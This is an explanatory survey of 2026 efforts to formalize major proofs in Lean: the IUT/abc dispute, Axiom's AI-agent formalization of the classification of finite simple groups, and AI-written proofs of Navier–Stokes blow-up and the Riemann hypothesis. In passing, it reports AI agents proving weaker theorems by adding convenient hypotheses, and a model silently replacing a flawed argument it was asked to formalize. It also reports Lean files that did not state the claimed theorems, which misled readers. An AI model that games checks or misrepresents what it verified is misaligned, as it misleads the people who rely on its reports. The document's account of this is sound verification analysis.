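LANA's members worked mainly in week-long meetings they call bootcamps. They encountered the problem at the first, in February 2025, and named it the "wall". After four more bootcamps, the last in San Diego in February 2026, they could state it as a single equation. LANA published the equation on 17 July 2026 in a 50-page report that deliberately simplifies many of Mochizuki's objects. The report is written in ordinary mathematics and contains no formal proof. LANA decided not to publish its Lean code with the report, although a promise of the code remains in one passage.

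The equation concerns the object that the two copies of arithmetic share, which LANA calls a basic prime strip. One part of this object is a line of real numbers with a marked point, the pilot, but no scale for measuring the pilot's size. The other part consists of groups of units, which are numbers that the relevant prime does not divide. Taking logarithms of the units produces spaces in which one can measure volume, and these volumes form a second line, which does have a scale. Measuring the pilot therefore requires a map from the first line to the second.

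If the strip comes from an elliptic curve, the curve's own arithmetic supplies such a map, because it determines how large *q* is. LANA calls this map η*q*. Mochizuki's algorithm ignores where the strip came from. It treats the pilot as a Θ-pilot, reconstructs from the symmetry groups how the pilot acts on the spaces, and measures its effect on a region *S*. This gives another map, η*S*, for each choice of *S*. The open question is:

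is there a suitable region *S* for which η*q* = η*S*?

If there is, LANA believes that Corollary 3.12 and the abc conjecture follow. The true size of the *q*-pilot would then be one of the sizes that the algorithm allows, so it could not exceed their upper limit. The whole difficulty is to show that the algorithm allows the true size.

Mochizuki maintains that the algorithm and the direct calculation are "two tautologically equivalent ways" to compute the same volume. One of his reasons is that the algorithm's output stays linked to the original *q*-pilot by isomorphisms, maps that match two objects perfectly. LANA observes that, taken literally, this is vacuous because any two basic prime strips are isomorphic. Two lines without a scale, each with a marked point, can always be matched by stretching one until the points agree, so the match gives no information about the size of either pilot.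 Mochizuki needs a particular isomorphism that preserves size, and his papers do not make clear which one it is or why it preserves size. ZEN University's *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026) describes the same two omissions in plainer words, as missing explanations of why the two calculations are equivalent and how one of several possible outputs is identified with the input.

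LANA has no proof of the equation, but finds it "not manifestly false". Its members have not decided whether the proof has a gap or they have failed to understand it, and they make no claim about how hard a repair would be. Many think the original paper contains no formalizable proof of the abc conjecture, but they could not all agree.

### What this means for the 2018 objection

Project LANA sides with neither party on the objection itself. It agrees with Scholze and Stix that their hexagon does not commute, so different routes through it give different answers, and that the rescaling needed to repair it would ruin the inequality. But it does not think Mochizuki's argument has to pass through the hexagon. Scholze and Stix compare pilots on opposite sides of the link. In LANA's reading, Corollary 3.12 compares two volumes on the same side, one calculated directly and the other through the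 algorithm. The indeterminacies affect the choice of *S*. They do not act directly on the final numbers, although Scholze and Stix seem to assume so in their 2018 report. LANA concludes that the hexagon "does not, by itself, establish a defect" in the strategy.

Woit (2026), in *Various and Sundry*, read the same report as a vindication of Scholze and Stix. He wrote that LANA had found a gap exactly where they had said it was, so the journal had published an incomplete proof and its refereeing had failed. A reader objected that LANA had diagnosed a different problem. Woit, who describes his opinion as that of a non-expert, answered that Scholze and Stix had never claimed to prove that the gap could not be fixed.

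The evidence supports Woit about where the gap is and the reader about why it exists. Both groups found the same unproved claim about matching copies of the real numbers in the same place, but LANA does not accept the argument that the claim must fail.

LANA's difficulty is also better evidence of a real gap than an ordinary reader's confusion would be. Scholze quickly repaired the weak points of his own proof. Here, Commelin and Topaz worked with an expert from Mochizuki's institute and put their questions to Mochizuki himself, but after more than a year they still had no argument they could write down. This is strong evidence that the published proof is incomplete by a journal's usual standard, but much weaker evidence that the equation is false.

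### Why success would settle more than failure

A completed formal proof would end the argument about whether abc is true, because the formal statement uses only whole numbers, prime factors and powers. It fits in a few lines and contains none of Mochizuki's terms, so it avoids the trouble with definitions that the Liquid Tensor Experiment had. Someone who thinks Mochizuki's definitions are nonsense could read the statement, look at the list of axioms and rely on the kernel to check the rest.

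Mochizuki warns in his 2025 report that people may misread what a piece of Lean code verifies. The warning applies to Corollary 3.12, whose formal statement would contain all the disputed definitions, but hardly to a complete proof of abc. Critics could accept that Lean had verified the corollary and still deny that it implies anything about abc. Finishing only the first of Mochizuki's five stages would therefore not settle the dispute.

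Even a complete proof might leave a dispute about credit. Flyspeck proved the Kepler conjecture without certifying the 1998 text, and a formal proof of abc that closed the gap with a new idea would likewise leave the 2021 papers incomplete as published. An AI system might also prove abc without using IUT. This is no longer far-fetched, since Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, as Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. But no AI proof of abc seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The nearest result is a 2025 formalization of a much weaker theorem, that abc holds for almost all triples. In *Autoformalization of the probabilistic abc-conjecture*, Srinivas (2025) wondered how often people had adjusted the blueprint before the AI succeeded.

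Failure to formalize the proof settles much less, because a failed attempt does not refute a theorem. Mochizuki can attribute any number of failures to the translators, and he has long said that outsiders who rewrite IUT end up with a different theory. LANA cannot rule out a translation error, since it acknowledges that its own understanding may be at fault.

A negative result would require a proof, most directly a formal proof that no suitable *S* satisfies LANA's equation. Mochizuki could still object that a basic prime strip leaves out part of his original object, as LANA admits it does. That objection is harder to make now, because he uses the term in his April note as another name for the original. It would lose nearly all its force if he approved the Lean definitions, including what counts as "suitable", before anyone knew the answer.

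Critics could also test the code that Mochizuki's own group writes. If somebody derived a contradiction from the results it assumes without proof, he could not blame a translator. He could say that the code was only a skeleton and revise it, but each revision would be on record, and critics could test the new version too. A disproof of the abc conjecture would also settle the dispute, though few number theorists expect one. It would require infinitely many exceptions for some ε, since the conjecture allows finitely many for each.

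Neither side appears to have committed to such a test in advance. Kawakami's prize comes closest, but winning it requires demonstrating an essential defect, and it is unclear whether showing that a step has no proof would be enough.

### Whether Lean can help when the definitions are in dispute

Some observers doubt that Lean can help. Mochizuki regards the distinctions between his copies as essential, while Scholze and Stix regard them as labels that one can remove without loss. If each side formalized its own version, both files might compile and the dispute would continue.

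Formalization can still help, because writing the definitions down forces each side to justify what it had treated as obvious. A formal version of the 2018 objection would need a proof that nothing is lost for every copy that Scholze and Stix merged, as "without loss of generality" steps did in Flyspeck. Mochizuki has been asking them for this proof. He would have to specify his isomorphism and prove that it preserves size. LANA calls the narrowing of the dispute in 2025 a major achievement in itself, with some justification. In 2018 the two sides could not agree on whether they were discussing the same theory, but now they have one equation that a mathematician could try to prove or disprove.

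The exchange of code in 2026 gives some support to the doubters, however, because Mochizuki and Project LANA could agree on how to read the code and still disagree on whether it contained the missing argument. After the San Diego meeting, Topaz wrote a Lean outline of the argument up to the problematic point, and Mochizuki's group used it to write code for the point itself. In his April note, Mochizuki wrote that the code had overcome the barriers to communication and recorded the logic of the final portion "in a nonnegatable fashion". Project LANA, apparently describing the same code in July, welcomed it as the first exchange in a common language but found that it still contained many black boxes and did not get past the problematic point.

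Lean can settle that disagreement only after someone replaces the black boxes with proofs. LANA intends to keep questioning Mochizuki and refine the open points until it can write them in Lean. Mochizuki plans a workshop on IUT for spring 2028, with formalization as one of its main topics.

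## The classification of finite simple groups, formalized in 2026

Axiom, an AI company, released a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups on 26 October 2026. By then, mathematicians had relied on the theorem for about forty years. Unlike Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture, the original proof had no prominent opponents. The limited doubt about it came from its length and the number of people who had written it.

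### What the theorem lists

A group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and reverse. The 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same form a group, and so do all the ways of reordering a deck of cards. Finite groups break down into simple groups much as whole numbers break down into primes, and the classification theorem lists every finite simple group. The list contains the cyclic groups of prime order, such as the five rotations of a regular pentagon, and the alternating groups, which are the reorderings of five or more objects that take an even number of swaps. It also contains sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, most of which one can build from matrices over finite number systems, and 26 sporadic groups that belong to no family. The largest sporadic group, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. Much of the difficulty lies in proving that the list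 is complete.

### Why doubt remained

*The Enormous Theorem* (Scientific American, December 1985) put the length of the proof at 15,000 pages. About 100 mathematicians wrote it in more than 500 articles, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026). Solomon's *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* (1995) dates most of these articles to between 1955 and 1983. Daniel Gorenstein, who had drawn up a 16-step plan for the work, announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but the part on "quasithin" groups still had a gap. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled it in 2004 with a proof of 1,221 pages. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon filled in another case missing from the original proof.

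Journals had refereed the articles one at a time. A referee could judge whether a paper's conclusion followed from the theorems it cited, but could not practically recheck those theorems and everything behind them. The articles also fit together badly. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, found that independent authors had used the same name for different objects, defined the same object in different ways, and left assumptions unstated. Only a handful of group theorists still know the whole argument. Since 1994 some of them have been publishing a more unified second proof, which nLab's *classification of finite simple groups* estimates at 5,000 pages, with seven of eleven planned volumes out by 2018.

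Meanwhile, results in number theory, geometry and combinatorics came to depend on the theorem. Few people expected it to be false, but its users could not name anyone who had checked the whole proof.

### Earlier formal proofs of parts of it

Walter Feit and John Thompson proved the first major part of the classification in 1963, in a paper of 255 pages. Their odd order theorem implies that every finite simple group has an even number of elements, apart from the cyclic groups of odd prime order. After formalizing the four colour theorem, Gonthier led a team that formalized the odd order theorem in Coq. They started from two books that had reorganized the proof, and finished in 2012 after six years. Nie and colleagues report that the formalization has about 150,000 lines, with some 40,000 for the theorem itself and the rest for supporting libraries.

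At that rate, formalizing the other 14,700 pages looked infeasible. In a November 2024 discussion on the Lean users' forum (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024), one participant called it "hopeless" to get people to formalize so long a proof and suggested using it as a standard challenge for AI.

Nie and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, took up part of that challenge in 2026. In about seven months, their AI agents wrote more than 994,000 lines of code. They formalized the odd order theorem again, this time in Lean, and continued through three later results to the Bender–Suzuki theorem, which classifies the simple groups that contain a certain kind of subgroup. The researchers had supplied three sources, and the agents found they needed twelve more. The twelve added sources made up about two thirds of the 1,037 pages the agents used.

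### Axiom's 24 days

Axiom's campaign completed the formalization. The Chinese technology outlet Machine Heart (机器之心) describes how it ran in *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026). On 1 October, Axiom's staff drew up a plan with 108 milestones and about 380 tasks, and the first AI agents began claiming tasks the next day. Some agents broke theorems into smaller ones, while others searched for existing results, wrote Lean proofs or reviewed statements. Mathematicians dealt with the main obstacles, and engineers kept dozens of agents working at once. One of the four core contributors was Bhavik Mehta, who had formalized Gordan's lemma for the Liquid Tensor Experiment.

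Early on, the agents often proved weaker theorems than the project needed by adding convenient hypotheses. Lean accepted these theorems because they were true. Axiom had to delete tens of thousands of lines that relied on such hypotheses. This wasted time, but it could not invalidate the final theorem, because applying a lemma in Lean requires proving its hypotheses.

On 10 October the agents finished proving that the Monster is simple. Three days later they wrote code all day but completed only one milestone, because the remaining tasks were too large for anyone to tell how close they were to done. Axiom split up these tasks and required the agents to explain how the smaller results would combine into the larger result it needed.

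The finished proof has 43.1 million lines, of which about 1.2 million came from the Tsinghua project. It contains no "sorry" and relies only on standard axioms. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say that the formalization follows the original proof, not the newer one, and list the 715 papers and books it draws on, compared with 139 for their initial blueprint.

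### The false step in the Unbalanced Group Theorem

The most serious error the agents found concerns a theorem about involutions, which are elements that do nothing when applied twice, such as a swap. Every group with an even number of elements contains one. In 1954 Richard Brauer proposed identifying simple groups by the centralizers of their involutions. The centralizer of *t* is the set of elements that commute with *t*, and is usually much smaller than the whole group.

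Cook (2026), in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, gives the definition on which the theorem rests. Let O(*G*) be the largest normal subgroup of *G* with an odd number of elements, where "normal" means that one can divide *G* by it. Then:

*G* is unbalanced if, for some involution *t* with centralizer *C*(*t*), O(*C*(*t*)) is not contained in O(*G*)

The alternating group on seven objects is an example. Let *t* swap objects 1 and 2 and also swap objects 3 and 4. The rotations of objects 5, 6 and 7 commute with *t* and form a three-element normal subgroup of its centralizer *C*(*t*). The whole group *G* is simple and has an even number of elements, so *O*(*G*) contains only the identity, and the centralizer has an odd part that *G* lacks. Such odd parts make it harder to recognise a group by its centralizers, and the Unbalanced Group Theorem classifies the groups in which they occur.

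Axiom began with John Walter's 1986 proof. Walter takes a simple group from a certain family, lets an involution act on it, and looks at the simple groups inside the involution's centralizer. His argument requires these groups to belong to the same family. The agents found that they do not always do so, and gave PSL₂(49) as a counterexample.

The counterexample is small enough to follow by hand. It uses the 49 numbers *a* + *b*i, where *a* and *b* are integers modulo 7 and i² = −1. PSL₂(49) consists of the two-by-two matrices of these numbers with determinant 1, with each matrix and its negative counted as the same element. Replacing i by −i in every entry is its own inverse, so one can add it to the group as an extra involution. It leaves unchanged every matrix whose entries contain no i, and these matrices form PSL₂(7), a simple group with 168 elements. But Walter's family leaves out PSL₂(7).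 The Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) explains in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that this is because 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime one less than a power of two.

A specific group that violates the claim refutes Walter's step, and a specialist can check that group against the printed text. As in the abc dispute, a failure to formalize the step would not have refuted it.

Switching to the newer proof would have required Axiom to formalize many more results. Its mathematicians instead consulted Solomon and Richard Lyons, two group theorists who had worked on the original classification. A theory that Solomon published in 1976, about the largest building blocks in the centralizers of involutions, suggested another route. The agents used it to prove a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which guarantees that the relevant simple group is preserved when one passes between certain subgroups.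 This result is Theorem 2.3 in a 35-page paper on the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Combined with existing results, Theorem 2.3 gives the version of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that the classification needs.

After the campaign, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter proof that uses only the older methods and does not need the new theorem. The gap could therefore have been repaired with the tools of the time, but it stood for forty years in a proof that the whole field relied on. It was also a larger fault than any found in Flyspeck or the Liquid Tensor Experiment, because Axiom had to replace part of Walter's argument, while the faults in those campaigns could be patched.

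### The other errors

According to Huxiu, the agents recorded hundreds of anomalies. Most were misprints, errors in tables or missing hypotheses. Axiom counts 34 as noteworthy and has promised to publish a full list of errata.

One of the 34 is in Aschbacher and Smith's 2004 work, which closed the quasithin gap. A lemma there states that two quantities are always equal, but for SL₂(5), the group of two-by-two matrices with determinant 1 over the integers modulo 5, one is 1 and the other is 2. Replacing the equation with an inequality makes the lemma true, but a later argument had used the equation, so the team had to extend an earlier part of the proof to cover the affected cases.

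Thirty-four deviations in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages, which seems low for a literature of this kind. The figure is probably an undercount of the errors in print, since the agents had no reason to examine statements their proof did not use. It also combines faults that differ greatly in seriousness. The evidence on the final result is much better, because the agents could correct or avoid every error they met, and the theorem they proved was the one Gorenstein had announced.

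### Who has checked the definitions

The formal theorem is that every finite simple group is isomorphic to a group on a list. To know what Lean has checked, a reader must therefore know how the groups on that list are defined, and the Monster is much harder to define than a prime number.

Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib. Axiom took its statement of the theorem from Tau Ceti, a library written by AI systems. The file containing the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti. Buzzard estimated on his Xena blog that about 5,600 of them, a little over 100 pages at 50 lines per page, contain the definitions that matter. As of 12 November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups carefully. Machine Heart reports that Axiom lists the review status in its repository as self-assessed.

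Such definitions need checking. In a small test, Nie and colleagues had their agents translate ten items from the literature into Lean without review, and only six translations were correct. With review and better instructions, all ten were correct. In their main project, eleven of the fourteen sections of one source failed review at the first attempt, although Lean had accepted the code.

Buzzard nevertheless considers Axiom's formal proof strong evidence that the statement is right. The strength of this evidence depends on the kind of mistake the statement might contain. Suppose the entry for the sporadic group J₄ actually describes some other group. The real J₄ is still finite and simple, so if it appears nowhere on the list, the theorem is false and Lean would not have accepted a proof.

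This reasoning covers all the sporadic groups at once. There are 26 of them, all different, and none belongs to an infinite family. Suppose the formal list has 26 sporadic entries, each describing one group, and defines the infinite families correctly. A proof that the list includes every finite simple group then guarantees that the 26 entries describe the 26 sporadic groups, although two groups could have exchanged names. Van Doorn (2019), in *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, stated the theorem in Lean without proving it, and defined most of the sporadic groups by generators and the equations they satisfy. A misprint in one equation could have reduced a group to a single element, and nothing in the file would have revealed it.

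The proof gives much less protection against a definition that is too broad. If the definition of "group of Lie type" admitted every finite group, for example, the theorem would be trivially true. Such a loophole is unlikely, because the agents added convenient hypotheses whenever they could and would probably have found it long before they had written 43 million lines. Machine Heart also reports that the library explicitly constructs the groups on the list, which leaves less room for a vague condition that unknown groups might satisfy. But only reading the definitions can rule out the problem. Readers should spend most of their time on the infinite families, although the sporadic groups look more difficult.

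Mathematicians who use the classification often need more than the list, such as how many elements a particular group has or which larger groups contain it, so a swapped name would matter to them. They may also want to cite one of the two million other declarations in Axiom's code, and the success of the final proof is little evidence that those mean what their names suggest. Guu (2026) gives a toy example in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*. A library could define "IsPrime" to mean a prime greater than 3, and then correctly prove that every such number leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who trusted the name would wrongly conclude that this also holds for 2 and 3.

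### What later users have tested

Axiom's definition of the Monster has had the best outside test. Igor Frenkel, James Lepowsky and Arne Meurman constructed the moonshine module, an algebraic object whose symmetries form the Monster. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a separate library that defines this module without reference to Axiom's code. The library's developers then proved in Lean that the module's symmetries form the same group as Axiom's Monster, without changing Axiom's definition. Guu proved a similar result by joining the two libraries. They describe the same algebra in different coordinates, so Guu constructed a translation between them and proved that it preserves multiplication. Lean checked this translation, whereas Flyspeck relied on a hand translation between proof assistants at a comparable join.

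Axiom's Monster could be the wrong group only if the other library had made a matching mistake, which is good evidence that this one entry out of 26 is correct. Other entries could be checked the same way, since Lean users have built many of the sporadic groups independently. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (2026) lists a repository with checked sizes and proofs of simplicity for fourteen of them, and proposes formal proofs that different constructions give the same group. Nobody seems to have published such comparisons for the rest of Axiom's list.

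No expert seems to have published a review of all the definitions by early December 2026, and such a review would apply only to the version the expert had read. Guu had to move one library to newer versions of Lean and Mathlib before the two libraries would work together, and any such change can alter what a definition means while the code still compiles. Guu expects that users will have to rely on maintainers who understand the mathematics and vouch for each release, much as readers of the original articles relied on the group theorists who wrote them.

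## AI-written proofs of 2026 and what a Lean check settled

Axiom's agents formalized a theorem that people had already proved. In the autumn of 2026, AI companies also released their models' proofs of open problems before any referee had read them. The Lean code settled something different in each of three releases. In September OpenAI published a written proof with a Lean version, and in October it published 722 papers, fewer than half of them with Lean code. In November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that outsiders could read only as Lean code.

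### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how the velocity and pressure of a fluid such as water change over time. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed grows without limit somewhere within a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offers a million dollars for a solution.

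On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force drives it. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), about ten thousand agents running an internal model found the proof in 88 hours, and formalizing and checking it in Lean took another 17 hours. The result leaves open the version without an outside force, which is what most people mean by the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize.

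Shortly before the announcement, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted Lean-verified blow-up results for related equations, from joint work with Alpöge. He held back a result on a version of Navier–Stokes with weakened viscosity because its Lean check had not finished. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, writes in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) that mathematicians now use Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before they have written it up in a form people can follow. The time-stamps did not prevent a quarrel over credit. Buckmaster says OpenAI started its run after hearing of his progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into Codex, its coding tool.

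OpenAI released a paper together with Lean code that it describes as a formalization of the paper's results. Bastounis and colleagues compared the two and found places where the mathematics differs, though a reader could easily conclude from OpenAI's description that Lean had checked the paper.

They begin with a school-level example of how this happens. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They wrote a wrong proof that factors the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked ChatGPT to put it into Lean. At *x* = 0 that product is −1, while the polynomial is 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and it compiled. The theorem is true, but the written proof is still wrong. An AI system that formalizes a paper keeps revising its code until Lean accepts a proof of the theorem. This procedure doesn't reward it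 for following the paper, and when the paper's argument is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding another one.

They found two such differences in OpenAI's paper, both in intermediate estimates. One estimate concerns recovering a function on a torus (a flat square with opposite edges joined) from *F*, its rate of change in the direction (√2 − 1, 1). Written as a sum of waves, *F* has one coefficient for each pair of whole numbers *k* = (*k*₁, *k*₂), and recovering the function essentially means dividing each coefficient by (√2 − 1)*k*₁ + *k*₂. This divisor can be small. It is about 0.071 for (5, −2) and −0.029 for (12, −5), so the division enlarges those coefficients about 14 and 34 times.

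To control the first *m* derivatives of the recovered function, the paper uses *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*, while the Lean code uses *m* + 5. A bound that needs more derivatives is weaker, so Lean did not check the estimate as printed. The printed estimate still holds when checked by hand. If *F* has *m* + 4 bounded derivatives, its coefficients shrink at least as fast as 1/|*k*|^(*m*+4). The small divisors enlarge the coefficients at most in proportion to |*k*|, and taking *m* derivatives enlarges them at most in proportion to |*k*|^*m*, which leaves 1/|*k*|³. The number of pairs at distance about *r* from the origin grows in proportion to *r*, so the coefficients at that distance add up to roughly *r* × 1/*r*³ = 1/*r*², which has a finite sum over all *r*. The Lean proof used 1/|*k*|⁴ where 1/|*k*|³ would have been enough. Its weaker bound was still strong enough for the rest of the formal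 proof, so this mismatch is no reason to doubt the theorem or the paper's lemma.

The other difference is in a lemma stating that two solutions of the same problem must agree. Without it, a second solution might stay smooth while the first blows up. Both versions bound the effect of pressure near the edge of a large ball of radius *R*, and in both, every term of the bound has a factor that shrinks as *R* grows. But the Lean bound also depends on how sharply the difference between the two solutions varies in space, and it does not imply the paper's bound. The paper cites a published theorem about an operator called the Riesz transform, while the Lean proof uses a more elementary fact about the same operator. The Lean version is stronger in one respect, because it holds at every moment and the paper's holds only at almost every moment.

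Lean therefore established that a flow with an outside force can blow up, but it did not confirm these two estimates as OpenAI printed them. Bastounis and colleagues also distinguish the theorem, which they accept as correct, from the written proof, which they do not claim is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues go further, writing that the correctness of a formal proof tells us nothing about the written one. A correct formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written one is correct, but it can be evidence for it. If a Lean proof keeps the paper's construction and changes some estimates, a fatal flaw in the paper becomes less likely. Flyspeck similarly made people more confident in the strategy of the 1998 Kepler proof without certifying its text. How much more confident we should be in the Navier–Stokes paper depends on how closely the rest of the Lean proof follows it, which nobody seems to have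 measured. Bastounis and colleagues suspect that there are more mismatches, and they think substantial ones are very likely in OpenAI's companion proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity.

They also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve. That result covers all possible mathematical texts, so it does not prevent a specialist from comparing one paper with one Lean file, although they found even two estimates slow to compare. If the Lean proof were translated back into English, somebody would still have to check the new text against the code, but only the translation could introduce errors, because the Lean proof is known to be correct.

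### The 722 papers of October

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers with 377 claimed proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. They cover pure mathematics, theoretical computer science and mathematical physics. The models spent an average of three hours on each result, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman notes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

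By 9 October OpenAI had withdrawn three algebraic geometry papers because of a misplaced minus sign. None of the three had Lean code. Formalization catches this kind of mistake because the kernel rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign. But experts had had only three days to read the some 400 papers without Lean code, so three withdrawals are weak evidence of how many errors the others contain.

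Some of the papers are hard to assess. Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton mathematician who studies black holes, could not name a specific flaw in several papers in his area because they were too vague to amount to proofs. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers as something like "raw data". Another mathematician complained that people now had to check everything OpenAI produced or concede that it had proved all the conjectures.

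The Lean code looked like a way out, because a reader could trust the papers that had it and wait for experts to read the others. In November Buzzard explained on his Xena blog why this is too simple. He set out four questions that people should ask about a Lean proof, particularly an AI-written one, before they rely on it:

| Question | How to answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper? | Someone who knows Lean and the subject reads both |
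| Does the code compile? | Run it, isolated from other files, on a large enough computer |
| Does it prove that statement, using only the accepted axioms? | Compare it with a separate, trusted copy of the statement and print the axioms |
| Do other kernels accept the proof? | Export the proof and run independent checkers on it |

Compiling a formalization can be a practical obstacle. When Buzzard tried to compile Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend him a 96-core machine. He also ran the code in a sandbox, since AI-written code could in theory delete his files.

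Buzzard counts 290 theorems in the October papers that came with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem. His example is Lech's conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. It predicts that the multiplicity of a ring, a whole number that measures how singular a point is, cannot drop when one passes to certain larger rings. One of OpenAI's papers has a proof of the conjecture in full generality, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not Lech's conjecture. Buzzard calls the corollary an impressive achievement in itself. Still, a reader who saw that the file compiles could easily have believed that Lean had verified the conjecture.

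OpenAI had not claimed that the code always covered the main theorem. Buzzard has the impression that it decided to publish while some formalizations were unfinished and included whatever existed. Another case concerns the Calderón problem, which asks whether measurements on the surface of an object determine how well its interior conducts electricity. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) notes that OpenAI's published Lean proof shows that the answer can be no for certain irregular materials. The OpenAI code does not prove the uniqueness theorem for smooth materials whose conductivity depends on direction, which is a different statement.

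Buzzard writes that around 45 percent of the 722 papers, or about 325, came with Lean code, but then speaks of 290 theorems. The most likely explanation is that the numbers count different things. OpenAI spread 377 claimed proofs over the 722 papers, so several papers can belong to one theorem. The share with Lean code was also growing, so the 290 could be an older count of papers, but only if it dated from the first three days. Quanta Magazine already put the share at 42 percent, or about 303 papers, on 9 October. Which number is used makes little difference to the conclusion, since 38 is 13 percent of 290 and 12 percent of 325.

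That leaves roughly 250 theorems for which the Lean code does state the main result. Buzzard had no reason to believe any of them would fail the remaining tests, but as of 12 November nobody had run those tests systematically. Commelin, now director of the Mathlib Initiative, which maintains Lean's library, told Quanta Magazine that statement matching needs human experts. Experts in a given subject who also read Lean are scarce, so this step does not speed up when AI systems write more proofs.

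*The Footprint Moved* describes a small audit in which the website Artificial Wasteland applied Buzzard's questions to 26 Lean files behind its own pages. The proofs were sound, and six kernels accepted all 26 files, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

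The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. The number of primes up to *N* is roughly *N*/ln *N*, and the size of the error in the best estimates depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The hypothesis puts all the zeros that matter on a single line in the complex plane, which would make the error about as small as it could be. Mathlib's statement of it reads, in ordinary notation:

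for every complex number *s* with ζ(*s*) = 0: if *s* is not −2, −4, −6, … and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is ½

Riemann already knew that the zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The condition *s* ≠ 1 is a precaution. The zeta function is infinite at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it one there by convention.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis and its generalization to Dirichlet *L*-functions, which play the same role for primes of a particular kind, such as those ending in 7. He released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Maier (2026) stresses in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that there was no paper. 凤凰网's *困扰数学界167年的世纪难题“黎曼猜想”，一夜之间被“证明”了两次* (2026) reports that the AI-written material ran to 250,000 pages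 and that Alpöge withheld it as unreadable "AI slop".

Lean's users confirmed the result within about a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities, expresses "full confidence" in the proof and goes through Buzzard's questions one at a time. The Mathlib Initiative and the Lean Focused Research Organization, the nonprofit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement.

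The statement was easy to check because, unlike the definitions behind Axiom's classification theorem, it was already in Mathlib and experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same exported proof. The community then wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly that statement. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. They checked an exported list of inferences instead of running Alpöge's code, so a malicious instruction hidden in it could not have affected them.

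These precautions made sense because developers had found and fixed faults in Lean itself during 2026. One was the kernel bug behind the false Collatz disproof. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows that another fault, outside the kernel, allowed a bogus proof of Fermat's theorem.

Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check on the university's servers and published the logs and scripts. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that the independent kernel nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 declarations behind them. The vetted statement and the many separate checks leave very little room for doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true.

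The Lean check could not show how the proof works. Rubinstein tried to work this out with help from Claude and two other AI systems, and by 22 November had a 265-page draft in the style of ordinary number theory. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical terms. The draft does not fully prove any of the thirteen and takes some of its inputs from the Lean code, so it outlines the proof but lacks the hardest parts.

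The original 17 million lines of code made the proof look more forbidding than it was. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a rewritten version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with an edition of about 300,000 lines intended to be easier to read. Rubinstein's group checked the short edition the next day, and six kernels accepted it. The short edition is less than one two-hundredth of the original length and shorter than the code of the Liquid Tensor Experiment. Since nearly all of the original lines were unnecessary, line count is a poor measure of how deep a machine-written proof is or how hard it will be to explain.

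### The human-written proof

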